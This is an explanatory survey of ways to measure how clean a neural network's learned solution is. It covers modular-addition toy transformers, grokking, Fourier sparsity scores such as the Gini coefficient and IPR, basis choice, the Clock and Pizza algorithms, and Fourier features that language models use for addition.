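# Measuring how clean a neural network's learned solution is

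## What a clean solution is, and the network on which it was first measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections on examples, so no person writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this procedure from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between input and output. Researchers can explain most networks only partly, but they have described a few very small ones almost completely with a handful of equations.

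A clean solution is a learned solution that a short, human-readable description accounts for almost entirely. High accuracy doesn't make a solution clean, because a network that has memorized its training examples one by one can answer all of them correctly, yet a full description of it would be about as long as the list of examples. The description must also cover how the network works inside. "It adds two numbers" is a short and true description of a pocket calculator, but it doesn't explain how the calculator gets its answers.

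The best examples come from toy networks, small networks that researchers train from scratch on one narrow, fully specified task. Pretrained networks, such as language models, instead learn from broad data, and many of their behaviours share the same weights.

Without a number, researchers can only judge how clean a solution is by looking at plots. A number would let them compare networks, for instance copies that differ only in their random starting weights. It would also let them follow a network through training, when test accuracy may stay flat for thousands of steps while the network's internals change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that varies continuously as an internal mechanism forms. They caution that researchers usually derive such a measure from the finished mechanism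 and then apply it to copies of the network saved earlier in training.

The most important reason to measure cleanness is transfer from small networks to large ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large real-world networks. Meanwhile, two leading groups have moved away from full explanation as a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. These decisions leave open whether large networks lack clean solutions or current tools fail to find them. A score that meant the same thing at both scales would help distinguish between these possibilities.

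Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that the individual parts are legible. This is a weaker property than the one defined above, because a network of a million legible parts could still need a description a million lines long.

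### A one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113

The reference case for this subject is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind present-day language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This means the count returns to 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12, so 50 + 80 gives 17.

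The input is three tokens, the units that a transformer takes in: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. An attention layer with four heads then moves information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to place on a and on b, then adds the weighted mix of their vectors to the vector at the equals sign. That vector then passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Two final matrices convert the neuron outputs into 113 logits, one raw score per possible answer, and a standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

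Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the correct answer, and about 4.7 when it gives 113 answers equal probability. The trained network has a loss of about 0.00000024 on questions outside its training data.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step, and set its strength to 1. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same modulus and split in its experiments.

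A basis is a set of directions used to write weights or activations as coordinates. The same vector can look messy in one basis and simple in another, just as a musical chord is a jagged curve when plotted over time and a few spikes when plotted by pitch. For modular addition, the useful choice is the Fourier basis, which expresses any function of the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles over that range. Inside the MLP, the neurons form what Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The vectors that pass between components have no preferred axes, so the researcher has to choose a basis for them.

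A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. They usually test this by ablation, replacing an activation with zero, an average or its value on another input. This removes the information the activation carried, and the researchers then check how much worse the output gets.

Superposition would make all of this harder. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed roles can arise for other reasons. Cammarata thinks the field misread its standard examples. The problem is largely absent from the addition network, because most of its neurons handle one frequency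 each.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating points around circles. First, for a frequency k, the embedding places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the point as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b. The network uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so it has five circles. Because a full turn brings a point back to where it started, numbers that are equal modulo 113, such as 130 and 17, land on the same point of every circle.

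The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points into the point for the sum. Two identities from school trigonometry describe the result:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both contain products, which no weighted sum of the inputs can produce. Some of the multiplication happens in attention, where an attention weight that varies with one wave multiplies a vector that contains another. Two of the four heads multiply this way, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly amplify the embedded waves. The neurons do the rest of the multiplication through ReLU.

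The last step compares the sum with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this is a weighted sum of two values the network already has, and the output matrices can compute it directly. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat some wrong ones by only a tiny margin. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves nearly cancels the false peak. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both of those frequencies but poorly at k = 52. If all five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

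This description leaves little unexplained. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the map from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a quadratic function of the waves of a single frequency. The leftovers are 79 neurons that fit less closely, 5% of the logit variance, and a sixth frequency in the embedding that later parts of the network barely use. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the logits outside the key frequencies, the loss went down, which is good evidence that the leftovers are mostly noise rather than a second mechanism.

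Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, but each with a different set of only three or four key frequencies. The short description is therefore a template that has to be completed with each network's own frequencies.

A clean solution does not have to be perfect. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler two-layer network without attention, in which each neuron contributes the right cosine plus some unwanted waves. Across many neurons with evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted part cancels. In their idealized version, where neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, the logits have their highest peak at the correct answer, a + b, and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. A description that left out the false peaks would be slightly wrong, but including them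 still takes only a line of algebra.

### How the solution forms during training

The addition network became famous for grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy reaches 100% early, but test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs before climbing to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000. From the accuracy curves alone, the network appears to learn addition suddenly.

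The inside changes far more gradually. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the key frequencies to divide the run into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network fits the training pairs, and the frequencies of the final algorithm play no part in it.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training loss and test loss both stay flat. Underneath, performance on the training pairs comes to depend more and more on the key frequencies, and the weights shrink overall.
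- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers, and only now does the test loss plunge.

So the rotation algorithm is in place before the network generalizes. The network answers new pairs badly for a while because the remains of memorization interfere, and its performance on them jumps when that interference goes away.

Nanda and colleagues offer a speculative explanation based on how much weight each solution needs. Storing examples takes more weight for every additional example, while the rotation algorithm takes the same amount however many there are. With enough data, the algorithm needs less weight to reach a given training loss, and weight decay favours whichever solution needs less. Their other runs fit this explanation reasonably well. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, and networks trained on only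 10% or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With no weight decay or other regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions), grokking did not occur.

The implications for language models are less clear, because their training differs in dataset size, weight decay and how often the network is trained on the same data. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

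### What a measure of cleanness can score

Proposed measures differ most in what someone has to supply before computing them.

Weight-only scores are calculated from the parameters alone. Two examples are the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared parameters, and the number of bits needed to store the weights. Anyone can compute these scores for any network, including one that nobody understands. However, they have no direct connection to the definition of a clean solution, because the calculation doesn't use a description.

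Basis scores require the weights or activations and a choice of basis. The Gini coefficient, which is near 1 when a few entries hold almost all of the total, can show that the addition network's embedding concentrates on a few Fourier frequencies. The Fourier basis suits modular addition because the task is mathematically equivalent to combining rotations. No one has a comparable reason to prefer a particular basis for most of what a language model does.

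Explanation tests require a finished explanation of the network. The researcher then checks how much of the loss the explanation recovers, whether a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour alone, and how large that circuit is. These tests come closest to the definition of a clean solution, but they are laborious. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures are specific to small networks on one task.

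These scores can conflict even on modular addition. In the network of He and colleagues, the weight norm kept growing while the test loss fell sharply and each neuron narrowed towards a single frequency. If a small norm counts as clean, the weight-only score got worse while the basis score improved. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Two of these reached a test loss below 0.00000001, and the rotation formula explained 86% and 89% of the variance in their logits, yet their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

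*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on small networks without attention, some of which were trained on modular addition with many wrong labels. The networks trained on these noisy labels got 0.40% of answers right, but their input weights held most of the phase pattern that the correct algorithm needs. Idealized networks built from the extracted phases reached 95.8% accuracy. A score based on that pattern in the weights would be high, although correct addition is a very poor explanation of the networks' outputs.

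## Sparsity in a chosen basis: Fourier spectra and the Gini coefficient

The Fourier transform of the addition network's embedding matrix has large components at a few frequencies and almost nothing at the others. A sparsity score summarizes this concentration in one number, but that number also depends on the formula, on whether the formula uses norms or squared norms, and most of all on the basis.

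### From an embedding matrix to one number

The embedding matrix of Nanda and colleagues has 113 columns, one for each number from 0 to 112, and 128 rows. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites each row of 113 values as a sum of waves. For a frequency k, the transform multiplies the value for each number n by cos(2πkn/113) and adds up the products to get a cosine coefficient. Using sines instead gives a sine coefficient. Nanda and colleagues transformed every row and then, at each frequency, took the norm across the rows (the square root of the sum of squares). Frequencies k and 113 − k have equal norms, so apart from the constant term there are 56 norms to compare. In the main network only six of them are sizeable, those of the five key frequencies and the barely used sixth.

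To score how concentrated these norms are, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists developed as a measure of inequality in wealth. Sort the N entries from smallest to largest, call the k-th smallest c_k and call their total S. Then

G = 1 − 2 · Σ (c_k / S) · (N − k + ½) / N

The formula multiplies each entry's share of the total by a weight that is close to 1 for the smallest entry and close to 0 for the largest. If all entries are equal, the weighted shares add up to one half and G is 0. If m entries are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, G = 1 − m/N.

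Two other scores are common. The Hoyer measure compares the plain sum of the entries with their norm:

Hoyer = (√N − Σc / √Σc²) / (√N − 1)

The inverse participation ratio, which comes from the physics of localization, is

IPR = Σc⁴ / (Σc²)²

If m entries are equal and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/m, so 1/IPR is roughly the number of frequencies in use.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, four of which come from the study of wealth inequality. The measures include the IPR, which is listed as kurtosis.

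| Criterion | Change to the list | Required effect on the score | Gini | Hoyer | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some of a larger entry to a smaller one | Falls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same positive number | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every entry | Falls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the whole list | None | Yes | No | No |
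| Bill Gates | Let one entry grow without limit | Rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Append a zero | Rises | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. The IPR fails the Robin Hood criterion. For example, moving 0.01 from the middle entry of the list 0.3, 1, 2 to the smallest makes the list more equal, but the IPR rises from 0.656 to 0.659 because the fourth powers give the largest entry so much weight.

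The six criteria aren't independent. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning to those two gives Babies. This matters for neural networks because padding the list with zeros must raise any score that meets the first four criteria. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications.

### How the choice of score changes the verdict

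The table below compares three idealized spectra for an addition network, each with five equal peaks. In the first column, the other 51 entries are exactly zero. In the second, they are all 5% as high as the peaks, like the faint residue a trained network might have. The third column has the same five peaks at modulus 59, where there are only 29 frequencies.

| Score | Five peaks, 51 zeros | Five peaks, 51 entries at 5% | Five peaks, 24 zeros |
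|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of the norms | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Gini of the squared norms | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hoyer of the norms | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| IPR of the norms | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The residue in the second column consists of 51 small entries. They make up 34% of the sum of the norms but only about 2.5% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared norms. The IPR and the Gini coefficient of the squared norms therefore hardly change, while the Gini coefficient of the norms themselves falls by more than a third.

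Choosing between norms and squared norms means guessing what the residue does, because the spectrum alone can't show it. If the residue is random noise that cancels out in the logits, energy (the squared norms) is the better guide and the network is still very clean. But in the middle of training, the remains of memorization are also spread thinly over many frequencies, and they spoil the answers on new pairs, which is a reason to use norms instead.

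In the third column, the algorithm is the same and there is no residue, yet the Gini coefficient drops from 0.91 to 0.83 because the list has fewer zeros. This follows from the Babies criterion. It makes sense if sparsity means the share of available frequencies that a network leaves unused, but having more frequencies available doesn't shorten a description of the network. The effect grows with the length of the list. With 4,096 coordinates, even 200 equal active entries would give a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The IPR stays at 0.20 in both clean columns, so its failure on the Babies criterion is an advantage when comparing networks of different sizes.

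The score also depends on whether it is computed for the whole matrix or for one neuron at a time. He and colleagues trained their main network at modulus 23, where there are 11 frequencies. Each of its 512 neurons learned a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 with similar strength. The network would therefore look extremely sparse if scored neuron by neuron. Taking the norm over all the neurons first, as in the procedure above, gives a nearly flat spectrum and a Gini coefficient close to 0.

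*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports much the same pattern at modulus 97. It scores each neuron by dividing its strongest Fourier component by the average of the non-constant ones. Most neurons score above 7.5, and nearly all the rest score below 5. In each high-scoring neuron, the weights from both inputs and the weights to the output share one dominant frequency. Across neurons, these frequencies are spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

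### What the scores found on toy networks

In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the Gini coefficient stays fairly flat during memorization and rises sharply during cleanup, both for the embedding and for the matrix that maps neurons to logits. The four other runs had very similar curves, although cleanup came at different times. The rotation algorithm is already in place before this rise, so the coefficient seems to reflect the removal of leftovers more than the arrival of the algorithm. That fits the worked example, in which a thin residue greatly lowered the Gini coefficient of the norms.

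The IPR has been used for longer on these tasks. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov found that its growth speeds up sharply at the onset of grokking. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Darshil Doshi and colleagues computed the IPR of each neuron. After grokking, the whole distribution had shifted to high values, and networks with more high-IPR neurons generalized better. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends this to sums of four numbers modulo 11, where the average IPR climbs steadily throughout training, while test accuracy rises only after the usual long delay.

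These numbers are hard to compare between papers because the maximum differs. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives an IPR of 1 for its exact solution, which was worked out by hand. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a neuron that follows one perfect wave gets 1/2, and unstructured weights get about 0.02 to 0.03. The maxima differ by a factor of two because the full Fourier transform of a real wave has two equal peaks, at k and p − k (where p is the modulus), which give an IPR of 1/2. Merging the two peaks before computing the IPR would give 1.

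A simple neuron can also score below the maximum. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* finds that neurons in its ReLU networks learn input weights close to a square wave, which jumps between two values. A square wave is about as easy to describe as a cosine, but in the Fourier basis it has a main frequency plus weaker waves at odd multiples of that frequency. The main frequency holds about 81% of the energy. On the scale where a pure cosine scores 1, an ideal square wave scores about 0.67.

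A high or rising IPR is also weak evidence that a network has grokked or soon will. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that generalized after a long delay with networks that learned modular addition steadily. The delayed networks had a mean IPR of 0.43 and the steady ones 0.53, so the networks that never went through grokking ended up at least as concentrated. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* tests whether a rise in IPR can serve as an early warning that test accuracy is about to jump. In transformers, the warning was triggered before grokking in nearly every run that grokked, but also in all seven runs that never did. In MLPs, it was triggered in all five networks trained on random labels, where there was no rule to discover. These results rule out treating a rising IPR as a sign that generalization is near, but the tests didn't cover its final level, which may still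 separate networks that grok from those that don't.

Other operations need other scores, or so it first appeared. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers at modulus 97 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and a range of polynomials. They proposed two measures, both of which keep the cosine and sine coefficients apart:

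- **Fourier Frequency Density** is the fraction of coefficients whose norm exceeds half of the largest norm of the same kind, cosine or sine. A low value means that a few frequencies dominate. Because it ignores everything below the halfway mark, the 5% residue in the worked example would not change it at all.
- **Fourier Coefficient Ratio** divides the smaller of the cosine and sine norms by the larger at each frequency, then averages over the frequencies. A low value means that the weights lean heavily towards cosines or towards sines.

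For addition and subtraction, the density in the embedding falls as the network groks, while the ratio stays high. For multiplication, the density stays at 1.0, so the network uses every frequency heavily, and the ratio falls. For ab + b, which contains a product and a sum, both measures fall. Whichever measure falls, its turning point closely matches the point where test accuracy levels off.

A researcher who doesn't know the operation wouldn't know which measure to watch. The pattern can also differ between layers of the same network. For sums of powers such as a² + b², the embedding looks like that of a multiplication network, while the map from neurons to logits is sparse in the way addition is. Furuta and colleagues also froze some embeddings at their random starting values, so these were neither sparse nor biased towards cosines. Networks with these embeddings still grokked addition,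 subtraction and multiplication, so generalization doesn't require a sparse embedding, even on tasks where researchers usually find one.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared architectures using a simpler score, the share of the embedding's energy in its five strongest frequencies. After the networks grokked addition modulo 97, this share was 98.5% for a transformer, 75.6% for an MLP with ReLU neurons, and 74.7% for an MLP with GELU neurons, a smooth variant of ReLU. The ReLU network took about three times as long to grok as the GELU network, so grokking time apparently had little effect on how concentrated the solution was.

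Manir and Rupa offer only thin evidence for their suggestion that attention pushes networks towards cleaner solutions. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the transformer and the MLPs used different optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates) and very different amounts of weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies is frequency 0, a constant that carries no information about which number the network received. Because the score counts only five frequencies, a network with seven equally strong frequencies and no residue would score 71%, slightly below the two MLPs. The MLPs' lower scores could therefore mean that they are messier than the transformer or only that they use more frequencies.

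### The basis has to be known beforehand

Using any of these scores assumes that waves over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the right coordinates. The point (1, 0) has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, the maximum for two entries. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same point coordinates of about (0.71, 0.71) and a Gini coefficient of 0. Similarly, writing the embedding in a randomly rotated basis instead of the Fourier basis would replace the few tall peaks with many entries of similar size, even though the network would compute exactly the same function.

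A network can rotate the 128 dimensions of its embedding and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing its outputs. This rotation doesn't affect the norms that Nanda and colleagues measure, because the norm at each frequency is taken over all 128 dimensions. The norms do depend on which waves the researcher picks for the number axis.

Modular multiplication is an example of choosing the wrong basis. Furuta and colleagues saw energy at every Fourier frequency and concluded that multiplication networks use them all. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this dense spectrum is an artifact of the basis. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is the same as adding their discrete logarithms, the exponents that produce the numbers from a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, the exponents 0 to 5 produce the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The numbers 2 and 6 have exponents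 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the number with exponent 5 is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 times 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

Ordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so ordinary waves fit it again. These reordered waves are called multiplicative characters. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that in this basis the embedding becomes sparse, the neurons cluster by frequency, and the algorithm is modular addition of these logarithms.

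A standard result on Gauss sums explains why the wrong basis produces a flat spectrum. A cosine and sine pair of multiplicative waves has the same norm at every ordinary frequency except 0, where its norm is zero. At modulus 113, an embedding made of one such pair would get a Gini coefficient of 0 in the ordinary Fourier basis and 0.98 in the multiplicative one. The same solution can therefore look as messy as possible or as clean as possible, depending only on the order in which the researcher lists the numbers.

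The choice of basis needs a justification that doesn't come from the weights it will score. Any single list of numbers, even a random one, has just one nonzero entry in a basis whose first axis points along the list. Trying bases until one looks sparse is therefore a mistake, and comparisons between bases need controls.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, ran such controls on multiplication networks. The study averaged each network's hidden activations for each answer, then ordered the answers by discrete logarithm, by size and at random. With the same fixed threshold for all three orders, structure appeared first in the discrete-log order, but the comparison was unfair because even untrained networks scored higher in that order. Sivasankar then required the score in each order to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. Structure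 still appeared first in the discrete-log order in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime tested, so the right basis does have an advantage, though the raw scores exaggerated it. The time when structure appeared was only weakly correlated with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18).

For operations that don't reduce to addition, such as combining two reorderings of a deck of cards, the right basis comes from representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group (here, each reordering), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The irreducible representations are the ones that cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition they are essentially the rotations at each frequency, which is why the Fourier basis works there. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes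 an earlier proposal that networks solve group tasks in general by multiplying such matrices, with angle addition as a special case. On all six finite groups that Sivasankar tested, the reading in irreducible representations reached the threshold before readings in random orders.

### Clock and Pizza: one spectrum, two sets of logits

Even if the basis is right and the spectrum is sparse, the network could work differently from how the researcher expects. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it could only add the two embedded numbers before its MLP. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, and both scored about 99.8% on the paper's circularity measure, which is 100% when each of the four main directions of the embedding is a single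 wave.

The network with ordinary attention follows the rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention follows what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two embedded numbers (w is now 2πk/59):

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The second factors place the midpoint on a line through the centre of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on the sum. On a clock face, 1 and 3 have their midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, and so do 0 and 4. The pair 6 and 10, which also adds up to 4 on a clock, has its midpoint on the same line but across the centre. To find the answer, the network has to identify this line, regardless of which side the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close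 to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily produce absolute values. The Clock needs true multiplication, which is harder to get without attention.

The first factor is the weak point of the Pizza. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, and the direction is lost. On a clock face both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 end up there, although the sums are different. In the logits this appears as an extra factor:

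Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The network compensates for the blind spot by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another. When Zhong et al. kept only one circle of the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the Clock network. He et al. found a squared version of the same factor in their network without attention, and they identify this factor as the cause of the network's false peaks at 2a and 2b.

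For each isolated circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explains a little over 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still explains about 75%, which someone who considered only that formula might have accepted as a decent fit with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues needed two more scores to separate the networks, and neither uses the spectrum. **Gradient symmetricity** is the cosine similarity between a logit's response to small changes in the embedding of a and its response to small changes in the embedding of b. In the Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same and the score is close to 1. In the Clock, the response to a depends on b, and the response to b depends on a. The Pizza network scored 99.4% and the Clock network 33.4%.

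**Distance irrelevance** measures how much the logit for the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. The Pizza network has a low score of 0.17 because the difference largely determines the logit, while the Clock network scores 0.85. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity conflict, Zhong and colleagues use the first to identify a Pizza and the second to rule out a Clock.

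With these scores they could sort many networks automatically. They added a parameter that sets the mix of constant and ordinary attention, and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks appeared to be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. Their threshold for circularity was a strict 99.5%, and most of these networks had artificially blended attention, so the percentages don't carry over to standard transformers. Still, perfect accuracy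 on a fully understood task doesn't guarantee the tidy spectrum of the reference network.

Researchers now disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm. They study the shape formed jointly by the activations of all the neurons that belong to one learned representation. Across hundreds of trained networks, they find that these shapes are equivalent for both kinds of attention.

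Part of the disagreement is about what should count as the same algorithm. If it's enough for the internal representations to have the same shape, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have the broader evidence, since they compare many more networks than the two that Zhong and colleagues analyzed in detail. If an algorithm also includes the network's confidence on each pair of inputs, the difference in the logits still needs an explanation. The spectrum can't settle the question, because the two networks score almost identically on it.

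## What Fourier sparsity shows in pretrained language models

Ordinary addition, such as 15 + 93, doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, and language models learn numbers from text that uses them as prices, years and page numbers. Researchers still found clear peaks when they applied the Fourier transform to models doing such sums, but they took longer to work out where the peaks come from.

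### Approximate sparsity in GPT-2-XL

Early evidence came from GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it (continued its training) on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in ordinary English, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

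To see what each layer contributed, they multiplied the output of every attention and MLP block by the model's final output matrix. This gave logits for the possible answers from 0 to 520, and they took a Fourier transform of the logits over those answers. In the last 15 layers, the spectrum was approximately sparse among fast waves (periods of about 10 or less), with peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2, for instance, raises the logits of all even numbers or all odd ones. The MLPs also produced strong slow waves, which raise the logits of all numbers of roughly the right size.

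The periods in GPT-2-XL follow from writing numbers in base ten, whereas the addition network's key frequencies vary with its random starting weights. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is the sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Peaks at these periods therefore appear whenever the last digit matters, whatever the reason.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of the attention blocks, the MLPs or both, and measured accuracy again.

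| Blocks filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The MLPs' slow waves determine the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves, mostly from attention, determine the last digit. The model's mistakes are consistent with this. Its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 when the slow waves were removed from the MLPs, and by less than 6 when the fast waves were removed from attention. The MLPs must also hold some of the last-digit information, because removing the fast waves from both kinds of block reduced accuracy far more than the two separate removals combined.

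In the addition network, deleting everything outside the key frequencies improved the loss. But deleting the low frequencies from GPT-2-XL's spectrum ruins its answers, so the sparse components are only part of the solution. The filters also removed whole bands, so the experiment doesn't test whether the few peaks would be enough without the weaker waves around them. In the single example of 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves in the final logits did have its maximum at 108.

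The peaks come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and neither its embedding nor its logits had peaks. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from random weights. With pretrained token embeddings held fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Something in those embeddings clearly helps with addition, but it may not be the periodic waves, since the embeddings contain much else.

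### A helix or a bag of rules

Two later studies examined language models that had not been fine-tuned on arithmetic, and their descriptions sound incompatible. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between six and eight billion parameters. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

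Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models place each number on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets hold nine functions of a, and the matrix C maps these functions to the model's activations. They fitted C by linear regression. To test the fit by patching, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's position with the helix fit for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer a + b rose. In GPT-J, patching in the true activation raised it by 8.34 and the helix fit raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much, with each measured at its best layer. A fit using the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the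 numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the nine functions aren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

In their account, the model then adds using a version of the Clock, the rotation algorithm from the toy networks. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into logits. A straight line would be a simpler code for numbers, but it would have to be extremely precise. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers, the fit explained 99.7% of the variance along that line, yet adding positions on it gave the right sum less than 20% of the time.

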